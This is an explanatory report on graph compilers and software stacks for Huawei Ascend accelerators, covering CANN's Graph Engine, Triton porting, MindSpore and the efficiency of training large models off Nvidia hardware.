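# Graph compilers for Chinese AI accelerators and the move of model training off Nvidia

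## What a graph compiler does, and what changes when the chip is not from Nvidia

A graph compiler takes a neural network, represented as a graph of mathematical operations, optimises the graph as a whole and turns it into a program for a particular chip. Developers train most large models on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. US export controls restrict China's access to Nvidia's advanced chips, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train on domestic accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend series and Cambricon's chips. Neither runs CUDA code unchanged, so an engineer or a compiler has to write a new program for every operation in a model.

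### One transformer layer, from PyTorch to the chip

A large language model consists mostly of a stack of near-identical transformer layers. Each layer normalises its input, multiplies it by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values, combines these in the attention step, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it back to the input. It then normalises this sum, applies two or three more matrix multiplications with a non-linear function in between, and adds the result back to the sum. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for writing models, a layer takes a few dozen lines of Python. Each step is called an operator, and the program that carries it out on the chip is called a kernel.

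PyTorch runs in eager mode by default. Each time Python reaches a line with an operator, PyTorch looks up the kernel for that operator and device, and the runtime (the layer of software that manages the chip's memory and queues work for it) launches the kernel. This makes models easy to write and debug, but as *PyGraph* (2025) explains, the framework has information about only one operator at a time. When a normalisation follows an addition, for example, the addition writes a whole intermediate tensor to the chip's main memory and the normalisation reads it straight back.

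In graph mode, PyTorch collects the operators before running any of them. TorchDynamo traces the Python function and records a computation graph, with operators as nodes and tensors as the edges between them. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. *Flashlight* (2025) describes how another component, AOTAutograd, records a backward graph along with the forward one.

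The next steps are similar across compilers. In the scheme described in *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026), the compiler first converts the graph into a high-level intermediate representation (IR), which still contains whole operators. It optimises this IR by computing constants in advance, removing duplicate and unused work, and fusing neighbouring operators into single kernels. It then lowers the program to a low-level IR, replacing each operator with loops, memory layouts and instructions that suit the target chip. The back end turns the low-level IR into machine code, and the runtime loads and launches the kernels.

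The gain depends on the operators. Wen and colleagues compared eager PyTorch with TorchInductor, PyTorch's standard compiler back end, on an Nvidia RTX A6000. A chain of element-by-element functions went from 1.101 to 0.134 milliseconds, 8.21 times faster, because fusion kept the intermediate results out of main memory. A normalisation with a residual addition ran 4.43 times faster. An attention block gained nothing and a two-layer feed-forward block gained about 1%, since nearly all their time went into matrix-multiplication and attention kernels that had little room for improvement. These were small synthetic inference tests, and the ratios will not carry over to training. But they suggest that much of a transformer's speed on Nvidia hardware comes from a few excellent kernels and not from the graph compiler. Another chip needs equivalents of those kernels before graph optimisation will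 help much.

Compilation also takes time. In the same tests, the element-by-element chain had to run 1,843 times before compiling saved time overall, and a convolution block 28,626 times. A long training run repeats the same step often enough to make up for the compile time, provided the tensor shapes stay the same. When they change, the compiler must build either a new kernel for each shape or one flexible kernel. For four new shapes, Wen and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds of compiling with separate kernels and about 0.76 seconds with a flexible one, which then ran 3 to 11% slower. Shapes tend to change in mixture-of-experts models because the number of tokens that reach each expert varies from batch to batch.

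A compiler can get its kernels from a library that engineers wrote by hand, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS or cuDNN, or it can generate them. Wen and colleagues note that generated code is often slower than the vendor's own, but the libraries cover a limited set of operators. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 540 operators in PyTorch's full library. Many of these need versions for several number formats and a backward counterpart for training, and no library can include every fused combination a new model might need. So most software stacks use both methods. CANN, Huawei's platform for Ascend, is typical. Its components, according to Huawei, include a hand-built operator library, a graph compiler, a kernel language with its own compiler, and a runtime.

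### TVM, MLIR and Triton

Chip makers seldom build all of this from nothing, and three open-source projects supply much of what they reuse.

TVM generates kernels from a tensor expression and a separate schedule. The tensor expression defines what to compute, for instance each element of a matrix product as a sum over an index. The schedule sets the order of the loops, the size of the tiles and what runs in parallel. According to *TVM* (2018), the paper that introduced the compiler, every scheduling step preserves the program's logical equivalence, so TVM can produce many valid versions of an operator for a chip. It then searches for a fast one, using a learned model to predict running time. A chip maker still has to supply a code generator for its instruction set, a description of its matrix instructions and on-chip memories that schedules can use, and hardware on which to time the candidate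 versions.

MLIR is a kit for building compilers. Its basic unit is the dialect, an IR with its own operations and types. One dialect may represent a matrix multiplication as a single operation, while another represents it as the loops that carry it out. A program can mix several dialects while the compiler lowers it step by step. MLIR comes with general dialects and transformations, but the chip maker must write the dialect that describes its own hardware, the steps that lower a program into it, and the final translation to machine code. Two compilers built on MLIR may therefore have little in common in their hardware-specific parts, so using MLIR does not by itself make a kernel portable.

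Triton is a Python-based language for writing kernels. The programmer writes a program for one block of data, and the chip runs many instances of it on different blocks. On a GPU, the compiler handles the tedious work of grouping memory accesses, allocating shared memory and synchronising threads, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025). TorchInductor also generates its fused GPU kernels in Triton. A good Triton compiler therefore gives a chip a way to run whole PyTorch graphs as well as hand-written kernels.

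Zhu and colleagues describe in detail what building such a compiler takes. They brought Triton to MTIA-2i, Meta's inference chip, whose units work on blocks of data and whose programs manage on-chip memory explicitly. They kept Triton's parser but replaced nearly everything behind it. Triton distinguishes only between off-chip memory and on-chip tensors, so the compiler had to assign each tensor a place in local memory, insert synchronisation between units, and determine whether each memory access could use a fast block transfer or needed slow element-by-element loads. The team also changed TorchInductor so that its fusion choices fit the chip's memory. Of 16 GPU kernels they ported, 11 worked directly and ran fast enough for the purpose. Their matrix-multiplication kernels consistently reached over 80% of the attainable speed, but used Triton extensions that exist only for MTIA.

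A chip maker can also connect to PyTorch without Triton. *TorchTPU* (2026) describes a back end for Google's TPUs that takes the graph from TorchDynamo and compiles it as one program in StableHLO, another compiler's IR. Its developers at first decided against going through TorchInductor, partly because they could reuse the compiler machinery they had built for eager mode.

### The Ascend chip

An Ascend core has separate units for matrix, vector and scalar work. According to *NeutronSparse* (2026), the cube unit multiplies two 16×16 tiles of 16-bit numbers in one cycle, which takes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps. The vector unit does element-by-element work and reductions on 128 such numbers at a time. Scalar units handle control, calculate addresses and issue instructions. The Ascend 910 described in *AMLA* (2025) has two dies, each with 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, or two vector cores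 per cube core. Together, those two vector cores process about one element for every 16 multiply-and-add steps the cube core performs. A scalar unit processes one number at a time, so it is far slower than either. Much of a kernel's speed therefore depends on which unit does the work.

Each core has small local memories, and the kernel has to issue every transfer into and out of them. A cube core has a 512 KB buffer, two 64 KB input buffers for the matrices and a 128 KB output buffer. A vector core has 192 KB, which Huawei calls the Unified Buffer. Transfers run in the background, and *HIVM* (2026), by the Huawei engineers Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues, states that they need "explicit unit synchronization via set/wait flags". If a flag is missing, a unit can compute on data that has not arrived, while too many flags leave units idle.

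In older designs, the cube unit could feed the vector unit directly. The newer designs that *NeutronSparse* covers (910B, 910C and 910D) don't have that path. Their cube and vector cores run separate instruction streams and pass data to each other through global memory, meaning the large shared cache and the main memory behind it.

On a GPU, by contrast, the same threads in a block can compute addresses, load data, rearrange it in shared memory and call the matrix unit, as *AscSpMM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. When one group of threads waits for memory, the hardware switches to another.

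In the feed-forward part of the transformer layer, a matrix multiplication comes just before a non-linear function. A fused GPU kernel can keep each tile of the product in registers and apply the function there. On a recent Ascend 910, the cube core writes the tile to global memory and sets a flag. A vector core then loads the tile into its own buffer, applies the function and writes the result out again. Fusion still saves a kernel launch, but the tile has to pass through global memory. Fusion gives its full benefit only if the vector cores work on one tile while the cube core computes the next, and whoever writes the kernel or the compiler has to arrange that overlap.

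GPU kernels also tend to start thousands of small program instances and let the hardware distribute them. An Ascend chip has dozens of cores. Instances beyond that number start in further rounds, each with its own start-up overhead, according to *Triton Operator Development Guide*, the manual for Triton-Ascend, Huawei's version of Triton. The guide recommends starting exactly as many instances as there are physical cores and having each one loop over many blocks. The number of instances also cannot exceed 65,535. Larger blocks reduce the number of instances but can overflow the 192 KB buffer, only half of which is available when the chip loads one block while computing another. If they do, the programmer has to split each block into sub-blocks, a level of tiling that the GPU version did not need.

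Alignment can also waste space in a vector core's buffer. Each row must fill a multiple of 32 bytes, so a row of three 16-bit numbers takes up 32 bytes instead of 6.

### Functional and performance portability

Code is functionally portable if the same source gives correct results on another chip. It is performance-portable if it also runs there at close to the speed the chip can attain. Simple Triton kernels are often functionally portable to Ascend. *Migrating Triton Operators from GPUs*, another of Triton-Ascend's guides, tells developers to replace "cuda" with "npu" in the surrounding Python code, leave the kernel unchanged and check the results. The vector-addition kernel in the guide needs no edits.

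*Best practices*, part of the documentation for Huawei's MLIR-based compiler AscendNPU-IR, gives an example of a correct kernel that runs slowly. The kernel performs layer normalisation and processes each row in blocks. The last block usually extends past the end of the row, so the kernel compares each column number with the row length and sets everything beyond it to zero. The vector unit cannot do this comparison on integers, so the compiler falls back on the scalar unit, which is less efficient. Adding a line that converts the column numbers to 32-bit floating point before the comparison fixes the problem. The conversion is safe because this format represents whole numbers exactly up to about 16.8 million, far beyond the width of a row here. The added line would serve no purpose on an Nvidia GPU, and nothing in the original source shows that it is needed.

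In *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Huawei (2026) measured the gap by having an AI agent rewrite 37 Triton kernels that already worked on the Ascend 950, the newest generation, to suit the hardware. The rewritten kernels ran 4.35 times faster on average (geometric mean), with a median of 2.73. The starting versions were conversions from PyTorch, not carefully tuned GPU kernels, so the figure overstates how much speed a good GPU kernel would lose by running unchanged on Ascend. One of the 37 had to find the two largest values in each group of scores, a step in choosing experts. Its first version used an instruction that returns the position of the maximum. Ascend's vector unit can find the maximum, but tracking its position takes an extra scalar stage with synchronisation. The Ascend 950 can also run threads as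 a GPU does, but forcing this kernel into that mode made it much slower because it switched off the vector path. A version that did not use positions ran 1.42 times faster than the original.

Correctness is also a poor guide to speed across different manufacturers' chips. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested AI systems on writing Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operators on six hardware platforms. Between 83 and 96% of the kernels written by the coding agent Claude Code were correct on each platform, but its speedup score fell from 0.86 on Nvidia to 0.18 on the platform labelled A. The agent wrote new kernels for each platform, so the benchmark did not test how the same code runs on different chips.

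The effect also appears in training kernels. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of post-training on Ascend, engineers rewrote a generic Triton kernel in Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level kernel language, and made it 2.10 times faster in the forward pass and 1.89 times faster in the backward pass. Part of the speedup came from switching to a shorter number format.

### Model FLOPs utilisation

For a whole training run, the usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. MFU divides the arithmetic that the model needs per second by the most that the chips could do in theory:

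MFU ≈ (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

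Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters trains on 1,000 chips and processes 1.25 million tokens per second. This requires 6 × 32 billion × 1.25 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Tarasov and colleagues give a peak of 800 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for the 2024 generation of the Ascend 910, so the cluster's peak is 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the MFU is 30%.

Published figures are calculated in slightly different ways. The full formula also has a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes this term, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits it because it came to only about 2% of the total. That report also excludes recomputation, which means calculating some intermediate results twice to save memory. It gives 21% for steady pre-training and 18% when the slow periods after restarts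 are included. A gap of two or three points between two runs may therefore reflect only a difference in how the figures were calculated.

MFU is also relative to each chip's own peak, which matters more when the chips come from different makers. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so 1,000 H100s would need an MFU of just over 24% to match the imaginary Ascend cluster. The run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so the run's MFU of 21% amounts to about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip. An Ascend 910 of the 2024 generation would need an MFU of 59% to do as much.

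## Huawei's Graph Engine: compiling whole models for Ascend

The Graph Engine (GE) is CANN's graph compiler. The Ascend chip can run the programs GE produces with very little help from the server's CPU. Developers can also train on Ascend without GE, by running operators from CANN's libraries one at a time. Most large PyTorch training on Ascend probably still works that way.

### From PyTorch or ONNX to a compiled model

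CANN's operator libraries, such as ops-math and ops-transformer, sit above its runtime, as does HCCL, a library that moves data between chips. A program can call operators directly through the aclnn interface, or GE can build them into a compiled graph. According to CANN's *GE Architecture Introduction*, both routes use the same operator definitions and implementations, which Huawei keeps outside GE.

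PyTorch connects to CANN through a plug-in, torch_npu, which supplies the CANN kernels in eager mode. For graph mode, the developer calls torch.compile with a back end from TorchAir, a library that comes with torch_npu. TorchDynamo records the graph. TorchAir then translates it into AscendIR, GE's graph format, and GE compiles it. Huawei calls this the online scenario because the framework starts the compiler while the program runs.

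In the offline scenario, a command-line tool called atc (Ascend Tensor Compiler) reads a model from a TensorFlow file or from an ONNX file, an open format for saving a model's graph outside the framework that created it. The tool maps each operator to its CANN counterpart and passes the AscendIR graph to GE, which writes the compiled program to an .om file that an Ascend machine can load directly. The computer that runs atc needs neither an Ascend chip nor PyTorch. Huawei's *Introduction to Graph Modes* presents this path as a way to deploy models after training, and notes that developers have to write any operator that CANN's library lacks and add it to the graph.

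### AscendIR and tensor shapes

AscendIR represents a model as whole operators connected by tensors, at about the same level of abstraction as ONNX or StableHLO. It also has control edges, which make one operator wait for another even though no data passes between them.

Because the graph's structure cannot change after compilation, GE can plan memory for the whole model and prepare the full sequence of launches in advance. The model can still contain branches if the graph includes all of them from the start.

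GE supports both static and dynamic tensor shapes. A transformer layer's shapes are static if it always receives 4,096 tokens, and dynamic if it receives 3,000 in one batch and 4,000 in the next. The operators and the connections between them stay the same in both cases. GE's developers often shorten the terms to "static graph" and "dynamic graph", which is confusing because GE does not support graphs whose structure changes.

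Static shapes allow far more optimisation than dynamic ones. One reason is tiling, the choice of how to cut each tensor into blocks for the cores. With static shapes, the host can work out the tiling once, during compilation. With dynamic shapes, it has to do this during the run, and the chip may have to wait. CANN's *GE Architecture Documentation* lists two ways to reduce this delay. GE can move the tiling calculation to a small general-purpose processor on the Ascend chip. Alternatively, the developer can specify the expected sizes, and GE compiles a static version for each one and chooses between them at run time.

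Pre-training often suits static shapes, since developers can cut text into sequences of equal length, although mixture-of-experts layers remain harder.

### What GE does to the graph

According to Huawei's *GE Working Principles*, compilation begins with a preparation stage in which GE works out the shape, number format and layout of every tensor from the inputs. GE also applies clean-up steps common to most graph compilers. Constant folding can compute the scaling factor in attention in advance, while common-subexpression and dead-code elimination remove duplicate and unused operators.

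GE then divides the graph among "engines", CANN's name for the components that can execute an operator. In the training example in CANN's *Engine Feature Analysis*, GE assigns calculations to the AI Core (the cube and vector units), communication to HCCL, and control flow to the runtime.

GE then fuses operators, using two methods. In the first, engineers write patterns by hand, each describing a small group of operators and its replacement, and GE searches the graph for matches. The results are predictable, and the engineers can tune the fused kernel carefully. But a new model that arranges the same calculation slightly differently may match no pattern, in which case someone has to write another.

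The second method, AutoFuse, generates the fused kernel itself. According to Huawei's *AutoFuse Overview*, AutoFuse first lowers AscendIR to AscIR, a more detailed IR modelled on the kernel language Ascend C. In AscIR, it compares the loops of neighbouring operators and combines those that fit together. It then schedules the combined loops, chooses tile sizes, writes Ascend C source code and compiles that into a kernel. AutoFuse uses symbols instead of numbers for dimensions that can change, so the generated code does not depend on one shape.

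AutoFuse mainly fuses vector operations. CANN's setup instructions list fusions of element-by-element operators with each other, with broadcasts (which repeat a small tensor to fit a larger one) and with reductions such as sums. In the transformer layer, this covers a normalisation with a residual addition, but not the matrix multiplications or attention, which still depend on library kernels and hand-written patterns. AutoFuse is also new. The update list in CANN's *GE (Graph Engine)* (2026) first mentions support for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, in February 2026, alongside other improvements to automatic fusion.

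GE can also recompile individual operators for the exact shapes in the graph. If every row has 4,096 numbers, for instance, the compiler could choose a block size that divides 4,096 evenly and leave out the code for a partial last block. That code caused the slowdown in the layer-normalisation kernel described earlier.

In the final stage, GE assigns operators to streams and tensors to memory. A stream is a queue of tasks that the chip runs in order, while tasks in different streams can run at the same time. GE can put a matrix multiplication in one stream and an unrelated transfer between chips in another. According to CANN's *Stream Allocation Constraint Document*, GE by default uses several streams for graphs with static shapes and one for graphs with dynamic shapes.

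For static shapes, GE assigns streams before memory, because whether tensors can share memory depends on which operators run at the same time. Two tensors can share memory only if every operator that reads the first has finished before the chip writes the second. CANN's *GE Memory Conflict Analysis and Handling Mechanism* describes checks against the errors that sharing can cause, including reads and writes in the wrong order. Training leaves less room for sharing than inference, because many results of the forward pass must stay in memory until the backward pass uses them.

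Planning memory for the whole graph can also make some operators unnecessary. If a model joins two tensors end to end, GE can place them next to each other in memory from the beginning, so the join needs no kernel and no copying.

### Sink scheduling and SuperKernel

In eager mode, the host sends each operator to the chip separately. If the operators are short or the host is slow, the chip finishes one kernel and then waits for the next, as Huawei's *reduce-overhead执行模式(aclgraph)* explains. Developers call such a program host-bound.

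GE's remedy is sink scheduling. According to Huawei's *Model Offload Scheduling*, the first run loads all operators into a queue on the chip without executing them. On each later run, the host sends a single task, and the chip works through the whole sequence by itself. Each launch has a small fixed overhead, partly from updating the addresses of the input and output buffers. The method needs static shapes because the host must finish all tiling calculations before it loads the sequence.

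An example with invented numbers shows when sink scheduling helps. Suppose a training step has 5,000 operators, the host takes 10 microseconds to send each one, and each kernel runs for 6 microseconds on average. The chip has 30 milliseconds of work, but the host takes 50 milliseconds to send it. Sending and running overlap, so the step takes about 50 milliseconds and the chip is idle for 20 of them. With sink scheduling, the host sends one launch. If that takes 1 millisecond, the step takes 31 milliseconds, about 1.6 times faster. If loading the sequence takes 50 milliseconds, three steps save enough time to make up for it.

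If the model is larger and each kernel runs for 60 microseconds, the chip has 300 milliseconds of work, and the host still needs only 50 milliseconds to send it. The step takes about 300 milliseconds in eager mode and 301 with sink scheduling, so sink scheduling saves no time.

Large training runs should be closer to the second case, since their matrix multiplications take a long time. But a run can contain stretches of short operators during which the queue empties. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's account of training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, names host-bound delays as a significant bottleneck. Different machines fell behind at different times, and each delay could make the rest of the cluster wait. Huawei's engineers used TaskQueue, which keeps the queue full by letting the host send operators ahead while the chip is still working, though the host still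 has to send every operator.

SuperKernel, an experimental feature, addresses the smaller start-up overhead that each kernel still has after sink scheduling. It creates one large kernel that calls already compiled kernels in turn, with synchronisation between them where the graph requires it. AutoFuse, by contrast, generates new code and can keep intermediate results out of main memory.

The developer must choose the operators and mark them in the Python code, according to Huawei's *图内标定SuperKernel范围*, a guide to setting a SuperKernel's scope. Huawei's example joins a matrix multiplication on low-precision numbers to the activation function that follows it. If the marked section includes an operator that GE cannot merge, GE skips that operator and builds separate SuperKernels before and after it. The feature works only with static graphs on Huawei's Atlas A3 systems. CANN's *SuperKernel 适配技能*,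 a set of instructions for AI coding agents, further limits it to the stage of inference when a model generates its answer token by token.

### How much training uses GE

Huawei publishes no figures on how many training runs use GE, but its documentation suggests that the share is small among PyTorch users. *Enabling the graph mode in PyTorch*, from the manual for CANN 8.0, states that TorchAir supports both training and inference in graph mode. The same page in the Chinese manual for CANN 8.1, *PyTorch框架使能图模式*, mentions only inference, as does the CANN 8.2 edition. This change suggests that Huawei no longer offers TorchAir as a main route for training, though it does not prove that training stopped working, and GE's design documents still use training as an example.

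"Graph mode" on Ascend can also refer to aclgraph, a second TorchAir mode that resembles Nvidia's CUDA Graphs. Like sink scheduling, it avoids sending each operator separately from the host, but it does not use GE to optimise the graph.

Even in inference, aclgraph has partly displaced GE. The *Release Notes* for vLLM Ascend, the Ascend version of the popular inference engine vLLM, announced the removal of the TorchAir graph mode. DeepSeek 3.2 still ran only in that mode, and the developers planned to move it to aclgraph in the next release. Huawei's own cloud service used TorchAir, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), but only for generating tokens, where shapes are small and mostly static. It processed prompts in eager mode because their lengths vary.

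Huawei's newer compilation work for training goes through TorchInductor. In August 2026, Zhang Wei's code change *Use bundled AscendC backend for torch.compile* updated torchtitan-npu, the Ascend version of PyTorch's TorchTitan library for large-scale training. Compilation is optional. When a developer turns it on, TorchDynamo and TorchInductor process the graph, and AutoFuse's code generator produces the Ascend C kernels. This route reuses a part of CANN that also works with GE, but it bypasses GE's graph optimisation and sink scheduling. The documentation lists three models by the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3, V3.2 and V4) that the library can compile in full. Similarly, the package description of Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* lists a working group on graph mode that covers Dynamo, Inductor and NPUGraph, and it does not mention GE.

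Host-bound programs also remain a frequent problem for customers in both training and inference, according to *基于Linux Kernel Trace的Host Bound问题分析*, part of the documentation for Huawei's performance tool, MindStudio Insight. The first remedies it lists are tying processes to particular CPU cores, improving the pipeline and replacing the memory allocator. Developers would need such measures less if most programs launched a whole compiled graph at once.

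Huawei's *GE Overview* lists TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, as well as PyTorch, as frameworks that can use GE. MindSpore is Huawei's own framework and also has its own graph compiler.

Measurements of GE against eager mode on the same Ascend training run are hard to find. Huawei's guides describe the benefits without giving speedups for training. The nearest evidence comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, who moved small training programs from Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C. One of them trains a language model the size of GPT-2 small on eight chips, and its authors had already tuned it heavily for Nvidia hardware:

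| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, compiled with torch.compile | 128 seconds |
| H100, eager mode | 338 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, first working version | 563 seconds |

Compilation made training 2.6 times faster on the H100, but on Ascend the compilation software did not produce a complete program that would run. Chen and colleagues estimate that the 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. If that were the only difference, the eager run would have taken about 445 seconds on Ascend. The remaining gap of nearly 120 seconds must come from other parts of the hardware and software, but it is much smaller than the time compilation saved on the H100.

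One optimization missing on Ascend affected the operation that shifts half of the features in each attention key by one token. The original code writes one slice of a tensor over another, which caused a series of copies there. The GPU compiler had removed these copies automatically. An AI agent rewrote the operation for Ascend, using the compiled GPU version as a guide, and cut its running time from 2.604 to 0.508 milliseconds. Similar changes throughout the program, found in about four hours, reduced the training time from 563 to 300 seconds, and a further round based on profiling reduced it to 285.

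So a graph compiler that worked on this program might have made it nearly twice as fast. The gain would probably be smaller for a frontier model, because a small model like this one has many short operators and spends a larger share of its time on overhead. In four other small workloads, including image models, the Ascend versions took on average 2.8 times as long as the compiled GPU versions at first, and 1.5 times as long after the same kind of rewriting.

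*ReviveMoE* (2026) found that recompiling the graph slows recovery from hardware failures during inference on Ascend. A saved copy of an earlier compilation can shorten the wait. Large training runs also restart after failures, so they would face the same delay, although a restart is a small part of a run that lasts for weeks.

### The opening of CANN and complaints about its quality

Huawei announced on August 5, 2025 that it would make CANN open source. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported this as a full release and contrasted it with Nvidia's closed CUDA, but the code came out in stages. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) gives the timetable that Zhang Dixuan, the president of its Ascend business, set in September. Huawei would release all of CANN's operators by the end of that month, and GE, Ascend C and the inference engine MindIE in December. GE's first public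 release came in January 2026, a month late.

Zhang also announced a technical steering committee for CANN and promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaFLOPS of computing power each year. The timetable did not list the chip's driver, its firmware or the part of the compiler that produces the final machine instructions. Publishing GE and the operators therefore lets developers follow a graph from PyTorch to a kernel's source code, but not necessarily to the hardware.

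Users need to be able to change the source because they still have to repair the software. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two demanding inference workloads on 16 Ascend 910 chips and needed twelve patches to vLLM Ascend to get the workloads running correctly. Some of the bugs caused crashes at start-up. A more dangerous one corrupted the model's output without an error message when the model was split into two stages on different chips. Operators and shapes that the graph mode did not cover fell back to eager execution, and Yu ran the larger model entirely in eager mode. Many of these problems were also hard to find in Huawei's documentation.

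Most of the patches fixed vLLM Ascend, not CANN itself. The plug-in was young, and Yu combined features that its developers had apparently never tested together. But some faults came from lower in the software stack. Under sustained load, kernels stopped with internal CANN errors, including attempts to access out-of-range memory addresses, and the service had to restart. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) also list known problems with CANN 9.0.0. A four-machine deployment of GLM5.1 may hang when handling very long texts, and another model may run out of memory.

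Graph mode's documentation has also drawn complaints. In *Can Ascend officially draft a documentation on the vLLM-Ascend adaptation*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user asked for an official guide. Someone replied that aclgraph was coming and that several teams were trying different approaches to automatic fusion, which Ascend would adopt once they matured. These parallel efforts may explain why Ascend now has several overlapping ways to compile a PyTorch model.

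Huawei has since published detailed design documents for GE that cover its memory planning, streams, shape handling and fusion. The March 2026 update to CANN's GE repository lists fixes for compilation failures in several edge cases, more tests and clearer organization of the documentation. These changes should help developers who work on the compiler itself, but a team that wants to train a PyTorch model in graph mode still has to find out which route supports that model. Chen and colleagues made their attempt with CANN 8.5, which Huawei released after announcing the opening.

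## MindSpore and China Telecom's Xing 4 models

MindSpore is Huawei's framework for building and training neural networks. Huawei designed it around a graph compiler, whereas PyTorch started as an eager framework and gained its compilers later. The state-owned operator China Telecom uses MindSpore to train its TeleChat and Xing language models on Ascend chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's report on the Xing 4 series, describes a main model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. China Telecom pre-trained this model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards.

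### From Python to MindIR

MindSpore's compiler represents a program in a graph IR called MindIR. According to MindSpore's guide to compilation, the compiler can build the graph by parsing the Python source, by reading Python's bytecode or by running the function and recording the operators. Developers mark a function for compilation with the decorator @mindspore.jit. All other code runs in PyNative mode, MindSpore's name for eager mode.

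Unlike AscendIR, GE's graph format, MindIR represents functions as well as operators. In an example from MindSpore's design notes, a function computes a = x − 1 and b = a + y, passes both to a second function that divides them, and multiplies the result by b. MindIR stores one graph for each function, and the call to the second function is a node in the first graph. A graph can also pass functions as values. For an if statement, a node called "switch" picks one of two function graphs and the next node calls it. Compiled models can therefore contain branches, loops and recursion.

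Huawei chose this design mainly to compute gradients. In eager mode, PyTorch records the operators as they run and then works backwards through the record. MindSpore's compiler instead transforms the graph before running it, a method called source transformation (CAPP Workshop slides, 2022). Each transformed function returns its usual result and a second function, which converts the gradient of the output into gradients of the inputs. For a product y = uv, the second function takes the gradient g of y and returns vg for u and ug for v. For f(h(x)), the new program runs h and then f, then calls their gradient functions in reverse order.

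The result is another MindIR graph, so the compiler can optimise the forward and backward passes together. This also works for branches, because each branch is a function with its own gradient function. PyTorch produces a comparable backward graph with AOTAutograd only when it compiles the model.

The jit_level setting controls how much the compiler optimises. At O0, it skips nearly all optional optimisations and launches the kernels one at a time. At O1, according to MindSpore's *Custom Fusion Strategy*, it breaks large operators into basic ones, regroups them and uses AKG, a kernel generator, to produce a fused kernel for each group. At O2, according to MindSpore's interface reference, GE compiles the graph and loads it onto the chip. However, MindSpore's *Multi-Level Compilation Architecture* lists O2 as not yet implemented, so the options seem to differ between versions or interfaces.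 It also lists O0 as the default, so a developer can compile a model and get no automatically generated kernels, only the fixed fusion patterns that MindSpore applies by default.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the framework also has to split it. In graph mode, a developer can specify how to divide the tensors of particular operators, and MindSpore's compiler adds the communication this requires. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compiler can also search for a division itself.

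HyperParallel, a newer library from the MindSpore project, plans less in advance. Its planner classifies each parameter by role, such as an expert weight or a normalisation scale, and uses the role to decide how to divide the parameter among chips. It then works out the communication between modules before training starts. Operators inside a module still run eagerly, which keeps the code easy to debug. The planner so far works only with PyTorch, while the part that divides the parameters works with both PyTorch and MindSpore.

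### What a PyTorch team has to change

A team can keep most of its PyTorch model code and run it on Ascend through torch_npu. Switching to MindSpore requires rewriting the model definition, data pipeline, optimiser and parallel set-up, and converting any saved weights. The training step also changes, because a MindSpore program usually applies a function called grad to the forward function instead of calling backward() on the loss. Custom Ascend kernels can in principle stay the same because both frameworks use CANN, but each kernel needs a MindSpore interface.

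The team then has to check that the new program trains the same model. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for China Telecom's previous series, whose largest model had 1.119 trillion parameters and ran on 8,192 Ascend devices. They first match the vocabulary, architecture, starting weights, number formats and data. They then run a tiny version on one device and compare the loss and gradients with those on the other platform. If these agree, they add devices, parallelism and parameters until a difference appears.

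In one project with thousands of devices, the initial loss matched in the two frameworks, but the training curves diverged. Comparing saved tensors showed that the frameworks applied weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step, differently. A compiler would not catch such an error because both programs are valid.

Individual operators also need numerical checks. Liu and colleagues compare each operator's output with that of a more precise CPU version and allow larger errors for operators that add up more numbers. For 16-bit inputs, their suggested tolerance rises from 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.2 for 200,000.

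MindSpore's rapid development used to make porting harder. *TechGPT-2.0* (2024) describes training on Ascend 910A servers with MindSpore 2.1.1 and reports that frequent updates to the framework and its model library made versions difficult to manage. The project used only four of its five servers for training because of potential problems with communication and parallel computing.

China Telecom has had direct help from Huawei. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) acknowledges engineering support from Huawei's MindSpore team, and about a third of the TeleChat3 report's authors work at Huawei. Huawei also collaborated on Xing 4. These models show that MindSpore can support very large training runs, but they are weak evidence that a team without such help could move to it easily.

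Huawei's engineers also develop for PyTorch. *HyperParallel-FSDP*, a paper by a mostly Huawei team, uses PyTorch for all of its experiments and describes the MindSpore version as a capability not evaluated to the same extent.

### Fewer and wider layers

China Telecom adapted Xing 4's architecture to the Ascend 910C, whose cube units are strong compared with its vector units and memory bandwidth. Every transformer layer includes normalisation and, in a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step that chooses the experts for each token. These steps barely use the cube units. A model with fewer layers runs these steps less often, and wider experts give the cube units larger matrices to multiply.

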